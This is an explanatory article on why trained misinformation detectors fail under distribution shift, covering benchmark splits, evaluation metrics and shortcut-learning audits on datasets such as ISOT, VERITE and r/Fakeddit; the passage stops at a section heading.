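# Why trained misinformation detectors fail on new kinds of manipulation, and how to test and improve them

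## What misinformation detectors learn, and what it means for them to generalise

A misinformation detector is a program that estimates whether a claim, article or social media post is false or misleading. Researchers build detectors because false stories spread faster than human fact-checkers can examine them. Detectors are usually supervised, which means that a developer fits a statistical model to items people have already labelled true or false. These detectors often do well on new items from the same collection but badly on falsehoods made by a different method. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, describe an arms race in which new manipulation methods appear faster than anyone can collect and label examples of them, so existing detectors perform worse whenever a new method appears.

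### How a supervised detector is made

*VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition of the task for captioned images. A dataset contains N examples (x, y), where x is an item, here an image with its caption, and y is its label, 1 for misinformation and 0 otherwise. The developer wants a function f that correctly predicts y from x, even for items it was not trained on.

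In practice f has two parts. An encoder turns the item into a list of numbers, so that similar items get similar lists, and a classifier turns the list into a verdict. The encoder is usually already trained. A common choice is CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web to give a picture and its caption similar lists. Papadopoulos and colleagues use CLIP to turn the image into 768 numbers and the caption into another 768, and train a small network on these numbers. Training means showing the network labelled examples, measuring how wrong its answers are (the loss), and adjusting its weights to reduce the loss. Training is end to end when it also adjusts the encoder's weights. Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) trained CLIP this way in *NewsCLIPpings*, with steps a hundred times smaller for the encoder than for the classifier.

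Many features separate the two sets of examples, and the loss falls when the network learns any of them, even one that has nothing to do with whether a claim is true. *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs* (Chen and Shu, 2023) surveys studies in which misleading tweets were longer than accurate ones, used a smaller vocabulary and had a more negative tone. These patterns are real, so a detector can rely on them successfully until someone writes a falsehood in a sober style.

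The usual test won't reveal the problem, because it doesn't measure performance on data from a new source. In *DeClarE*, Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues (2018) set aside a tenth of their claims for tuning, split the rest into ten parts, and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Every test claim therefore came from the same fact-checking website as the training claims. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that such a score estimates the expected error on further data from the same source.

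Detectors also differ in their input. Some use only the claim, while evidence-aware detectors such as DeClarE also use retrieved documents. For each PolitiFact claim, Popat and colleagues took the top 30 Bing results, extracted a relevant 100-word snippet from each article, scored the claim against each snippet and averaged the scores. On Snopes claims, a text-only network correctly classified about 65% of true claims and 64% of false ones, compared with 79% and 78% for DeClarE. On PolitiFact claims, the gain was smaller, from 63% and 62% to 67% and 70%, and DeClarE's input also included which politician had made the claim, which has some predictive value but isn't evidence about the claim itself.

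Image-and-text detectors take a picture and its caption together. Luo and colleagues showed why detecting some falsehoods requires both. On their mixed test set, a CLIP detector given only the image was right 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. With the caption added, it correctly accepted 70% of the true pairs and caught 50% of the false ones, an average of 60%, which is better but still weak.

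### Ways of making a falsehood

In an invented example, the mayor of Lesk, Ana Brandt, opens a footbridge on 3 May. The local paper prints a photograph of her smiling beside the ribbon, with the caption "Mayor Ana Brandt opens the Lesk footbridge". Both the photograph and the caption are genuine. Someone who wants to mislead people has several options.

The easiest manipulation to produce is a false claim, such as "The Lesk footbridge closed after two days with cracked supports." Some false claims reverse a true one while keeping nearly all its words, as in "Mayor Ana Brandt did not open the Lesk footbridge." Either kind can be paired with a picture that makes it look more credible. *MMFakeBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes such pairs, some with a real photograph taken from another story and some with an AI-generated image.

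A manipulator can also leave the caption alone and alter the photograph, say by painting a crack into the bridge. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a true caption about boats on the Thames accompanies a generated image with the Queen's face in the water.

A forger can also mislead without altering anything, by using an out-of-context pair, which joins the true caption to a real photograph of something else, such as Brandt arriving at a courthouse the previous year. Luo and colleagues automated this by searching a news archive for a picture that suits the caption, based on overall similarity, the person shown or the type of scene. They required the two stories to be at least 30 days apart, to avoid matches that happened to be correct. Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish out-of-context pairs from miscaptioned images, where the photograph is the right one but somebody has written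 a false caption for it, such as "Mayor Brandt celebrates her acquittal."

The remaining types involve editing faces. Shao, Wu and Liu (2023), in *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation*, built a dataset called DGM4 using four operations: swapping the main face for a random celebrity's, reversing the face's expression, replacing the caption with a different one about the same person, and flipping the caption's sentiment words. They applied these separately or in combination, without coordinating image and text. The Lesk photograph might end up with a film star's face above Brandt's name. This conflict between what the image shows and what the text says is called a cross-modal inconsistency. In an aligned manipulation, the forger also puts the film star's name in the caption. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Artificial Misalignment*, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues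 (2025), in *The Coherence Trap*, built large datasets of aligned manipulations, called SAMM and MDSM respectively.

| Benchmark | Items | What is false | How the false items arose | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snopes | 4,341 claims | The claim | Real rumours, judged by fact-checkers | Popat and colleagues |
| PolitiFact | 3,568 claims | The claim | Real statements by US politicians, judged by fact-checkers | Popat and colleagues |
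| NewsCLIPpings | 988,283 pairs; 85,360 in the balanced mix | The pairing | Automatic search for a plausible wrong photograph | Luo and colleagues |
| DGM4 | 230,000 pairs | Face, caption or both | Uncoordinated automatic edits | Shao and colleagues |
| MMFakeBench | 11,000 pairs | Claim (30%), image (10%) or pairing (30%); the rest are true | Older datasets plus AI-generated text and images | Liu and colleagues |
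| SAMM | 260,970 pairs | Face and caption, in agreement | Face edit, then a language model adjusts the names or emotions | Shen and colleagues |
| MDSM | 441,423 pairs | Face, caption or both | Face edits; a vision-language model writes text to suit the image | Zhang and colleagues |
| VERITE | 1,000 pairs | Caption (338) or pairing (324); 338 are true | Snopes and Reuters fact-checks; wrong photographs found by image search | Papadopoulos and colleagues |

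Some dataset names in the left column refer to more than one version. *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2021) also reports results on "PolitiFact" and "Snopes", but its versions contain 13,581 and 5,069 claims, keep the finer-grained ratings and use Google snippets as evidence, so its scores aren't comparable with those from the versions in the table.

Software made most of the image-text fakes, and *Latent Reconstruction from Generated Data for Multimodal Misinformation Detection* (2025) warns that a model trained and tested on synthetic fakes may learn the quirks of the generating process. *Probabilistic Concept Graph Reasoning for Multimodal Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that a gap persists between synthetic and real misinformation. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a similar problem in self-driving cars. A company trained a roadside detector on images from a game engine. The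 detector performed very well on other images from the engine but disastrously in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned to recognise that texture.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. The probability of encountering item x with label y is p(x, y) in training and q(x, y) in use. We can write p(x, y) as p(x) p(y | x), which is how common the item is times how likely the label is given the item, or as p(y) p(x | y). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts the standard forms of shift by which of these factors changes between training and use.

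| Form | Training | Use | In the Lesk case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) p(y \| x) | q(x) p(y \| x) | The detector learned from stories about bridges and now gets stories about vaccines |
| Label shift | p(y) p(x \| y) | q(y) p(x \| y) | Fake bridge stories look the same as before but have become rarer |
| Concept shift | p(x) p(y \| x) | p(x) q(y \| x) | "Ana Brandt is mayor of Lesk" becomes false after an election |

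In practice, moving from one dataset to another combines all of these changes. About 73% of the Snopes claims in DeClarE are false, compared with about 48% of the PolitiFact claims, so the label frequencies change along with the topics and style. The labelling rule can also change, even when nothing in the world has. PolitiFact's editors use six ratings, and Popat and colleagues counted "half true" as true. A dataset that counted it as false would give the same sentence the opposite label.

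Names for these shifts vary between papers, so readers have to check the definitions. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses "label shift" for a change in p(y | x), which most other papers call concept shift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change over time in the joint probability of inputs and labels, which covers all three rows of the table.

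In theory, a new manipulation type is mostly covariate shift, because the items are unfamiliar but what makes an item false stays the same. In practice, it can affect a detector more like concept shift. Suppose a detector has learned to measure how well the picture matches the caption. In DGM4, a poor match is a sign of forgery. In SAMM, the forged items have matching pictures and captions, so a poor match is a weaker sign of forgery or no sign at all, even though the definition of a fake hasn't changed. I think this is the central difficulty, and it is why better accuracy on the old data may not improve accuracy on the new data.

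Dive into Deep Learning points out that nobody can learn a robust classifier without some assumption about how the training distribution p relates to the new distribution q, because every label could flip while the inputs stayed the same, and unlabelled data would not reveal the change. Under pure covariate shift, the standard correction weights each training example by q(x)/p(x), so that examples typical of the new data count for more. But this requires that everything in the new data had some chance of appearing in training. For a manipulation type that nobody had used when the training set was made, p(x) is zero and the weight is infinite.

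Whether a detector generalises depends on what changes between the training data and the test data. A detector may work on new claims from the same website but fail on claims from another website, or work on both but fail on edited photographs. A held-out test checks one such change at a time by excluding a whole dataset or manipulation type from training and then testing the detector on it.

### Three meanings of "semantic shift"

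The phrase "semantic shift" and its close relatives cover three quite different things.

One meaning, which suits the name best, is an edit that changes what an item says while barely changing its wording or pixels. An obvious example is changing "Mayor Ana Brandt opened the Lesk footbridge" to "Mayor Ana Brandt did not open the Lesk footbridge". The edit flips the label, but if an encoder gives both sentences nearly the same numbers, the classifier has little information to tell them apart.

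Another is a change in subject matter, as when the news moves from footbridges to elections. This changes the mix of items but not what any individual item means. Chen and Shu call this "temporal shift", though it could also be called "topic drift".

An image and its text can also disagree. Shao and colleagues call this semantic inconsistency and the SAMM paper calls it semantic misalignment, but "cross-modal inconsistency" is clearer. It is a relation within a single item, and it is neither necessary nor sufficient for falsehood. *MOMENTA* (2026) notes that text and image can agree and jointly misrepresent an event, and a careless editor can put the wrong photograph on a true story.

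The meanings of "generalise" can overlap. When Shao and colleagues flip the sentiment words in a caption, they change its meaning and also make it conflict with the photograph, though less than swapping the whole caption would. The remedies overlap much less. Monthly retraining may keep a detector up to date on topics without teaching it how "not" changes a sentence's meaning, and a module that compares pictures with captions can't help with a claim that has no picture.

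### Reading the scores

A detector's verdicts on a labelled test set fall into four groups, and all the common scores are calculated from the number of verdicts in each group. *MERIT* (Shopnil, Duwal and colleagues, 2025) provides a worked example. MERIT is a zero-shot system, meaning it was not trained on labelled examples of the task. A vision-language model inspects the image, compares it with the headline and searches the web, and then a final "judge" step combines the findings. The researchers ran both the full system and the judge alone on the validation set of MMFakeBench, which has 1,000 items, about 700 of them false. The counts below are calculated from the published rates, and the last column shows an imaginary detector that flags everything.

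| | Full MERIT | Judge only | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| False items flagged | 554 | 700 | 700 |
| False items missed | 146 | 0 | 0 |
| True items let through | 197 | 8 | 0 |
| True items flagged | 103 | 292 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 75.1% | 70.8% | 70.0% |
| Sensitivity | 79.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity | 65.7% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.4% | 51.3% | 50.0% |
| F1 (false items) | 81.7% | 82.7% | 82.4% |

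Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of false items that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of true items that it lets through. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged items that really are false:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

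F1 ignores the true items that a detector correctly lets through. This makes it nearly useless as the main measure on data where 70% of items are false, where the imaginary detector gets a higher F1 than full MERIT. Balanced accuracy correctly gives the imaginary detector 50%, as it does any detector that always gives the same answer.

Some papers instead report macro F1, the average of the F1 for false items and the F1 for true items. Full MERIT's macro F1 is about 71.5%, ten points below its ordinary F1 of 81.65%. Shopnil and colleagues compare the 81.65% with 74.0% for MMD-Agent, an earlier system from the makers of MMFakeBench, running on OpenAI's GPT-4V. But the precision, recall and accuracy published with that 74.0% are consistent with it only if it is a macro average, and MERIT's macro F1 is slightly lower.

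Precision also depends heavily on how common falsehoods are, so label shift can greatly reduce it. On the validation set, 84% of the items that MERIT flagged were false. If the same system ran with the same sensitivity and specificity on a feed where one post in twenty is false, then out of 1,000 posts it would flag about 40 of the 50 false ones and about 326 of the 950 true ones. Roughly one flag in nine would be right.

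## Deciding which changes the detector must survive

The requirement that a detector "should generalise" is too vague to test, because new data can differ from old data in many ways. The developer has to specify which difference matters, such as a new year or a new publisher, and test for it. Researchers often skip this step. Xiao and Mayer's *SoK* surveyed 248 well-cited papers on misinformation detection and found that their tasks often differ meaningfully from the problems online services face.

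### From a requirement to a split

A split is a rule for dividing a dataset into three parts, for training, choosing settings (validation) and testing. The usual rule is random, so every publisher, month and subject appears in all three parts.

Suppose a social network wants to run a detector next year on links to news sites, including sites that don't exist yet. The detector must work on later articles and on unfamiliar publishers, and each requirement needs its own split. For the first, the developer sorts the articles by date and tests on the latest ones. For the second, the developer moves everything by some publishers into the test set. The validation articles for this split should come from a third group of publishers, so that the developer chooses settings that work on unfamiliar sites without adapting them to the test sites. For comparison, the developer also trains and tests the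 detector on a random split with parts of the same size. The gap between the random split's score and the score on either of the other splits estimates how much that change lowers the detector's performance.

The estimate is rough because the changes overlap. If the developer holds out all coverage of an epidemic, the test articles are also about health and come from particular months. Testing the same detector on other articles from those months shows how much of the drop in performance the dates could explain.

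### Six splits of one benchmark

*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) introduces misinfo-general, a benchmark that makes such splits possible on a large and varied collection of news. It builds on existing corpora that other researchers gathered for rating the reliability of publishers. Each article takes its label from its publisher's rating on the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and nobody checks the article itself. This method, known as distant labelling, takes little enough work to cover many publishers over several years. The benchmark also includes information about each publisher that a developer can use to divide the data.

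The benchmark has six axes, meaning six properties that can differ between training and test. The examples in the table are invented.

| Axis | What differs in the test set | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The year | Train on articles from one year, test on the next |
| Event | A specific news event | Train without any coverage of the Lesk footbridge, test on that coverage |
| Topic | The subject matter | Train on politics and sport, test on health |
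| Publisher | The source | Train without the *Lesk Courier*, test on it |
| Political bias | The leaning of the source | Train on left-leaning and centrist sites, test on right-leaning ones |
| Misinformation type | The kind of unreliable source | Train on hyperpartisan sites, test on conspiracy sites |

Since the labels belong to publishers, "misinformation type" here means a kind of publisher, not how someone made a particular falsehood. A good score on this axis is therefore no evidence that a detector can handle, for example, reversed claims. The benchmark also contains no image-text manipulations.

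Verhoeven and colleagues trained a simple classifier of a common kind, which takes one article at a time and has no other information about the source. It did particularly badly on new classes of publisher. Its performance fell less than they had expected on articles from the same publishers in other years. Three of the six axes (publisher, political bias and misinformation type) change who wrote the articles, so a developer building for an open platform should probably start with those. The time and event splits are more useful to a newsroom that monitors a fixed list of sites.

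An unfamiliar publisher can make a detector less accurate even if what makes an article unreliable stays the same. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University explain that covariate shift does no harm to a model with a very accurate estimate of p(y | x), but most models approximate it only near their training examples. Articles from a new publisher may be far from all of those examples.

The averages also hid that the classifier did worse on publishers with few articles in the data and treated publishers of different political leanings differently. Verhoeven and colleagues point out that ordinary classification scores don't necessarily reveal such behaviour. A detector could have a respectable F1 score while wrongly flagging one side's accurate reporting far more often than the other's. Publishing sensitivity and specificity separately for each leaning and for small publishers would let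 a platform see these differences before using the detector.

### What a publisher's label can show

Verhoeven and colleagues sort datasets by whether experts judged a single claim, a whole article or a publisher. Judging claims gives the best labels but costs the most, and it removes the context in which people saw the claim. Judging publishers is cheap but adds errors, because unreliable publishers also run accurate stories, and reliable ones print sensational pieces to attract readers. Besides factual accuracy, a publisher's rating covers how it frames stories, where it gets its information, who funds it and its political leaning.

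The effect on scores can be large. If an unreliable site has 100 articles in the test set and 30 of them contain a falsehood, a perfect fact-checking program would flag those 30 and score a sensitivity of 30% on this site. A program that had learned to recognise the site's headline style would flag all 100 and score 100%. Holding out the publisher prevents the program from learning that site's style, but it could still rely on habits that many unreliable sites share.

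A publisher-labelled benchmark therefore can't measure what share of false articles a detector catches, but it is better suited to comparing splits. If a detector's performance drops much more on new publishers than on new years, and the same people labelled both test sets by the same method, label errors are a less likely explanation for the difference. They are still possible, because the held-out sites may print more accurate stories. Verhoeven and colleagues say that affordable, high-quality labels are still unavailable at a realistic scale, and they aim only to estimate the generalisation gap more accurately. A developer who needs to know how well a detector classifies individual articles could have fact-checkers label a few hundred from the held-out publishers, then check whether the splits still rank in the same order by detector performance.

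### What the passage of time costs

Time is the easiest axis to test, because nearly every dataset records dates. Stepanova and Ross (2023), in *Temporal Generalizability in Multimodal Misinformation Detection*, measured its effect using r/Fakeddit, a collection of about a million Reddit posts. They used the roughly 650,000 posts from June 2008 to November 2019 that had both a title and an image. Their detector was basic even then. A pretrained text encoder turned the title into 768 numbers, a pretrained image encoder, ResNet-50, turned the picture into 2,048, and a small network classified the combined list. They didn't adjust either encoder, and they couldn't reproduce the higher scores published on the same data. The exact scores are out of date, but the design is still a good model for a temporal test.

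Their first experiment compared a random split with a chronological one, keeping the training, validation and test sets the same size in both. The chronological split used posts up to April 2019 for training, posts from the next three months for validation, and posts from July to November 2019 for testing.

| | Random split | Later posts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, true or false | 85% | 81% |
| Macro F1, true or false | 85% | 78% |
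| Accuracy, six classes | 76% | 72% |
| Macro F1, six classes | 60% | 52% |

The fall in macro F1 is the "7-8%" of the paper's abstract. It is a fall in percentage points, so on the six-class task the detector lost about 13% of its original score. (The paper's discussion section swaps the figures for macro F1 and accuracy, but the results agree with the abstract.)

Part of this fall comes from a change in the share of false posts rather than from posts becoming harder to judge. Macro F1 depends on class frequencies, and false posts made up 61% of the whole dataset but only 31% of the later test set. Sensitivity fell by 13 points while specificity rose by 4, so balanced accuracy fell by only 4 or 5 points. These changes and the published accuracies imply that, on the random split, the detector caught roughly 88% of false posts and let through roughly 80% of true ones. With those rates unchanged,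 the lower share of false posts alone would have lowered macro F1 from about 84% to 81%, which is around half of the fall.

Stepanova and Ross used a second experiment to separate the two causes. They trained on posts up to May 2017 and tested on five later periods of about five months each. Then they repeated the test on samples with the same class frequencies in every period, leaving only changes in content.

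| Test period | False posts | Accuracy | Accuracy at fixed class frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2017 – Apr 2018 | 76% | 82% | 60% |
| May – Sep 2018 | 73% | 79% | 59% |
| Sep 2018 – Feb 2019 | 41% | 48% | 46% |
| Feb – Jul 2019 | 37% | 48% | 45% |
| Jul – Nov 2019 | 31% | 40% | 42% |

Much of the detector's early success came from a favourable mix of posts. Its accuracy fell from 79% in the first period to 48% in the last, but a program that always answered "false" would have fallen from 76% to 31%, and the detector beat it throughout. Content mattered as well. The last column shows that accuracy fell by 13 points between the second and third periods even with the frequencies held fixed.

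Stepanova and Ross concluded that changes in content mainly reduce recall and changes in class frequency mainly reduce precision. Half of this follows from arithmetic. Let TP be the number of false posts the detector flags, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of true posts it flags by mistake. If false posts become α times as common but are otherwise the same, TP and FN both grow by a factor of α:

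sensitivity = αTP / (αTP + αFN) = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = αTP / (αTP + FP)

The α cancels in the first line but not in the second, because FP counts true posts. So a fall in sensitivity between two periods is a sign that the false posts themselves have changed, regardless of how many there are.

Their third comparison was a dummy classifier meant to guess "false" at the rate seen in training, but its published scores don't fit that description. It scored 76% when 76% of posts were false, which a fixed-rate guesser can only do by answering "false" every time. Answering that way would have scored 31% in the last period, but the paper reports 47%. This is a reason for some caution about their finding that the detector did no better than guessing from the third period onwards.

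The advice to retrain about once a year is based on the third period, which began about 450 days after the training data ended. The researchers couldn't tell whether the sudden change in that period came from Reddit or from the way the dataset's creators collected posts. Every post takes its label from its subreddit (a forum within Reddit), so everything from r/theonion counts as satire and everything from r/mildlyinteresting counts as true. The share of false posts can therefore change only if the mix of subreddits changes. But the mix can also change while the share of false posts stays fixed, so what the experiment treats as a change in content may partly be a change in source.

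The same doubt applies to the most encouraging result, that photoshopped images stayed easy to detect. The detector classified 87.2% of them correctly on the random split and 86.5% on the later posts. Stepanova and Ross suggest that editing techniques change more slowly than the subjects of the pictures, which is plausible. But all the posts in that class come from one subreddit, r/psbattle_artwork, so the detector may have learned only what that forum's posts look like.

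The later measurement on misinfo-general fits this reading. When Verhoeven and colleagues kept the publishers the same and changed the year, performance varied less than expected. The comparison is loose because one study used news articles and the other used captioned pictures. Still, it suggests that developers should use two temporal splits, one with the same sources as before and one with whatever sources appear in the new period. Otherwise, they may schedule yearly retraining to fix a problem that a wider range of publishers would have fixed better.

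### When the standard for misinformation moves

All of these splits depend on the labels staying correct. Yee, a philosopher of science, disputes this assumption in *The limits of machine learning models of misinformation* (*AI & Society*, 2025), citing the r/Fakeddit study as part of the argument.

According to Yee, people always judge misinformation by some community's conventions for using that kind of information. They apply the label when they think someone has broken those conventions, usually by saying something untrue or misleading. This works only while the conventions are reasonably stable, and empirical and historical studies show that they often don't stay stable for long. A detector trained on judgments made under one set of conventions is then used under another, which is a case of concept shift.

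Yee distinguishes five kinds of distribution shift and considers three responses. The first is to train on a larger fixed dataset, which Yee finds inadequate. A bigger archive records the old conventions more precisely but doesn't contain the new ones. The second is social engineering, which would presumably mean steering people's standards so that they continue to match the model. Yee rejects this as unethical. The third is dynamic sampling, in which developers keep collecting fresh judgments. Yee prefers this but doubts that it can fully succeed, because the judgments rest partly on values, and programmers have no good way to express changing values in code. Yee concludes that these models are at most a kind of recommender system and not literal truth detectors. On this view, a misinformation detector predicts what a community will reject, much as a film recommender predicts what a viewer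 will like.

Existing datasets give Yee considerable support. Verhoeven and colleagues found that dataset builders disagree about whether satire and propaganda count as misinformation. Most definitions require an intent to deceive, yet some datasets contain falsehoods that volunteers wrote on request, and others count a claim as misinformation when credible information is lacking. In r/Fakeddit, old propaganda posters count as misleading content. Yee's description fits misinfo-general particularly well, since a detector trained on it learns to predict how one organisation would rate an article's publisher.

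The argument is weaker for narrower questions. Either the crack in the photograph of the Lesk footbridge was there when the photographer took it or someone painted it in later. The picture of Ana Brandt outside the courthouse comes from the previous year, and a caption that dates the opening to 5 May is wrong if the opening took place on 3 May. These answers don't depend on a community's conventions or on what anyone thinks of Brandt. *Broadening Misinformation Research* similarly distinguishes objective misinformation, which contradicts reality, from attributional misinformation, which people label false within a particular way of weighing evidence. The claim "The closure proves that the mayor is incompetent" is largely attributional, as is a complaint that an accurate article left out the council's reply.

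Yee could answer that deciding what to do with the facts still requires value judgments, and this is right. Photographers crop and brighten pictures all the time, so somebody has to decide how much alteration matters. The photoshopped images in r/Fakeddit are altered, but many are jokes that fool nobody, and Stepanova and Ross find it odd to treat them seriously as misinformation. Still, whether someone edited a picture can be a plain fact even if calling the picture misinformation is a judgment. A detector that reports only whether a picture was edited is a truth detector in the ordinary sense, though an imperfect one, and Yee's conclusion seems too strong for it.

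Some apparent changes of standard are changes in the world, as when an election makes "Ana Brandt is mayor of Lesk" false. Storing each claim with its date removes this kind of concept shift without any value judgment, because "Ana Brandt was mayor of Lesk on 3 May" stays true. The available evidence can change too, and *Broadening Misinformation Research* treats the retrievability of evidence as a property of a claim at a particular time. Nobody may be able to trace the courthouse picture on the evening of the opening, but an image search might find the original a month later.

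A developer can test whether labelling standards have changed by adding one more split, with the same items but new labels. Fact-checkers take a few hundred items from the old test set and label them again under current rules, without seeing the old labels. If they often disagree with the old labels on satire or framing but almost never on dates and edited pictures, the developer knows which labels need regular updates and which can stay. A second group relabelling the same items under the old rules would show how much of the disagreement is ordinary inconsistency between people.

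## Checking whether the benchmark can be solved by shortcuts

A well-chosen split is little help if a detector can score well by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has no bearing on truth, such as a publisher's house style. A few easy experiments can reveal shortcuts: training a model too simple to check facts, training on only part of each item, removing the obvious cues, testing on other sources, and rewriting the items.

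### A model too simple to check facts

Checks for shortcuts usually start with a word-count model. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) uses one to audit "Fake and Real News" (also known as ISOT), a collection on which accuracies above 99% are common. It contains 21,417 true articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged.

For each word or pair of adjacent words in an article, Verma's model computes

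x = (1 + ln n) × (1 + ln((1 + N) / (1 + d)))

where n is how often the term occurs in the article, N is the number of training articles and d is the number of those that contain the term. Rare terms therefore count for more, and repeating a term adds only a little. The model scales the values so that long articles have no advantage, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up. A high enough total means "false". The model has no facts to compare the article with and almost no information about word order.

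The best of Verma's four word-count models misclassified only 68 of 7,766 test articles, an accuracy of 99.1%. Because word counts alone can produce this score, a high score on ISOT is no evidence that any detector checks facts. In the learned weights, the strongest signs of a true article included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are newswire habits. The strongest signs of a false one included "video", "featured image" and "getty images", which come from web publishing.

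*A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) reports a more restricted test on dozens of datasets, in which a classifier saw only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, excluding words like "the". It still did far better than guessing on six collections of claims and on six of the nine collections of longer texts, including ISOT. In TruthSeeker2023, one of the six claim collections, nearly all tweets that mention politicians, "vaccines" or "pfizer" are labelled false. A detector trained on these tweets could learn to treat a politician's name as a sign of falsehood.

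Estimating the highest score a detector could get without shortcuts also helps. Thibault and colleagues asked eight experts to judge whether anyone could verify the claims in 29 datasets. All eight found that at least half of the claims they saw were impossible to judge without looking something up. For example, "The senator said the earth is flat" is unverifiable because it doesn't identify the senator. Suppose a detector without search can't judge half the claims in a balanced dataset. If it guessed on those and judged the rest perfectly, it would be right 75% of the time, so a score of 95% would suggest shortcuts. Thibault and colleagues recommend reading at least 25 items that the detector got right and 25 that it got wrong, which would have exposed the problem in most of the datasets they examined.

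### Training on part of the input

If a detector does as well without part of its input, that part contributed nothing to its score. Verma discarded the articles, kept only their subject labels, and got an F1 score of 100%. The true articles are all labeled "politicsNews" or "worldnews", while the false ones have six other labels, so any detector that receives this field can classify the articles without using their text.

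Evidence-aware detectors can be tested on the claim alone and the evidence alone, as Hansen and colleagues did in *Automatic Fake News Detection*. On political fact-checking datasets, they most often got the best results from the evidence alone, and adding the claim made almost no difference or worsened the results. A model that never receives the claim can't be checking whether the evidence supports it. A 2022 follow-up with the same main title attributes the result to features typical of evidence about fake news.

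This finding is less serious than it seems, because the claim is usually the search query used to find the evidence. If someone searches for "The Lesk footbridge closed after two days" and the top result calls the story a hoax, a model can infer that the claim is false without seeing it. But the reversed claim, that the footbridge did not close, would probably bring up the same results and get the same verdict, which would be wrong. DeClarE's advantage over a text-only network doesn't show whether it compares claims with evidence, since the snippets alone might have produced the gain. A developer should train one model on the claim alone and another on the evidence alone, then measure how much the full detector improves on the better of the two.

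Papadopoulos and colleagues applied the same test to images and captions. They found that a detector given only the image or only the caption could beat one given both on two widely used benchmarks, VMU-Twitter and COSMOS. The table shows the detectors' accuracies. For the detector given both, it shows the better result from two ways of combining image and text.

| Test data | Image only | Text only | Both |
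|---|---|---|---|
| VMU-Twitter | 83.7% | 74.7% | 80.5% |
| COSMOS | 64.4% | 72.6% | 66.9% |
| r/Fakeddit | 90.1% | 90.9% | 95.1% |
| NewsCLIPpings (one subset) | 53.7% | 50.0% | 84.3% |
| VERITE (three classes, so chance is about 33%) | 34.8% | 43.7% | 52.1% |

The scores in the VMU-Twitter row are inflated because the settings were chosen using the test set, as in earlier papers. With a proper validation set, the image-only detector still scored higher, at 81.0% to 77.3%. On r/Fakeddit the combined detector did best, but detectors could reach 90% with only the image or only the text, so a high score there is weak evidence that a detector compares the two.

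VMU-Twitter has only 410 training images for more than 16,000 tweets, so each image appears many times with different text. Many of the images are also edited. When the researchers gave their combined detector one image with three different captions, it labeled all three pairs "true".

COSMOS has the opposite problem. Papadopoulos and colleagues classed 48% of a sample of 200 COSMOS pairs as asymmetric misinformation, in which either the image or the text contains the falsehood and the other adds little. An example would be a false claim that the Lesk footbridge has closed, illustrated with a stock photograph of a bridge. Platforms still have to catch such posts, but a text detector can do it, so these pairs don't test whether a detector can relate an image to its caption.

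VERITE excludes these pairs and adds modality balancing, which means using the same image or caption in both a true pair and a false one. In the Lesk example, the ribbon photograph would appear once with "Mayor Ana Brandt opens the Lesk footbridge" and once with "Mayor Brandt celebrates her acquittal". The true caption would appear again with the courthouse photograph. An image-only detector must give both pairs with the ribbon photograph the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong. A text-only detector has the same problem with the true caption.

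Balancing doesn't fully remove the advantage, because each false caption appears only once. A text-only detector that recognised all 338 false captions and called everything else true would be right on 67.6% of the 1,000 pairs, well above the best combined detector's 52.1%. The researchers made false captions harder to recognise by deleting words such as "allegedly" and rewriting the captions to match the grammar of the true ones. In practice, no text-only detector scored above 43.7%.

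VERITE's protection against shortcuts also depends on keeping all three of its classes. When Papadopoulos and colleagues compared only true and miscaptioned pairs, each caption belonged to just one class. One text-only detector scored 64.8% on this comparison, slightly above the 64.5% of the better version that combined text and images. Developers who use VERITE should therefore keep all three classes and publish the single-input scores beside the main result.

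### Removing the obvious cues

When a simple model solves a benchmark, one response is to delete the cues that revealed the answers and keep using the benchmark. Verma tested how well this works on ISOT, using the same kind of word-count model for each row of the table.

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject label only | 100% |
| Headline and text as published | 99.4% |
| The same, without duplicates | 98.7% |
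| The same, without the Reuters name and dateline | 98.9% |
| Without duplicates or Reuters marks | 98.1% |
| … and without the 100 most predictive words | 96.0% |
| … and without the 1,000 most predictive words | 92.6% |
| Headline only, without duplicates or Reuters marks | 92.7% |

The Reuters name appears in 99.2% of the true articles and 0.04% of the false ones, and 19% of the test articles also occurred word for word in the training set. Fixing both problems lowered F1 by only 1.2 points, because the remaining text contains other cues that work nearly as well. The small drop therefore doesn't show that the marks were harmless. A detector trained on just 543 articles from the cleaned version, 2% of the usual number, still reached an F1 of 93.3%.

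Verma explains that cleaning can't solve the problem because all the true articles in ISOT come from Reuters and all the false ones come from other outlets. The rule "flag what isn't in Reuters style" therefore fits the training data as well as "flag what is false". Training favours whichever rule is easier to learn, and the style rule is much easier. Only data in which style doesn't predict truth, such as true and false articles from the same publisher, can separate the two rules.

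### Testing on other sources and events

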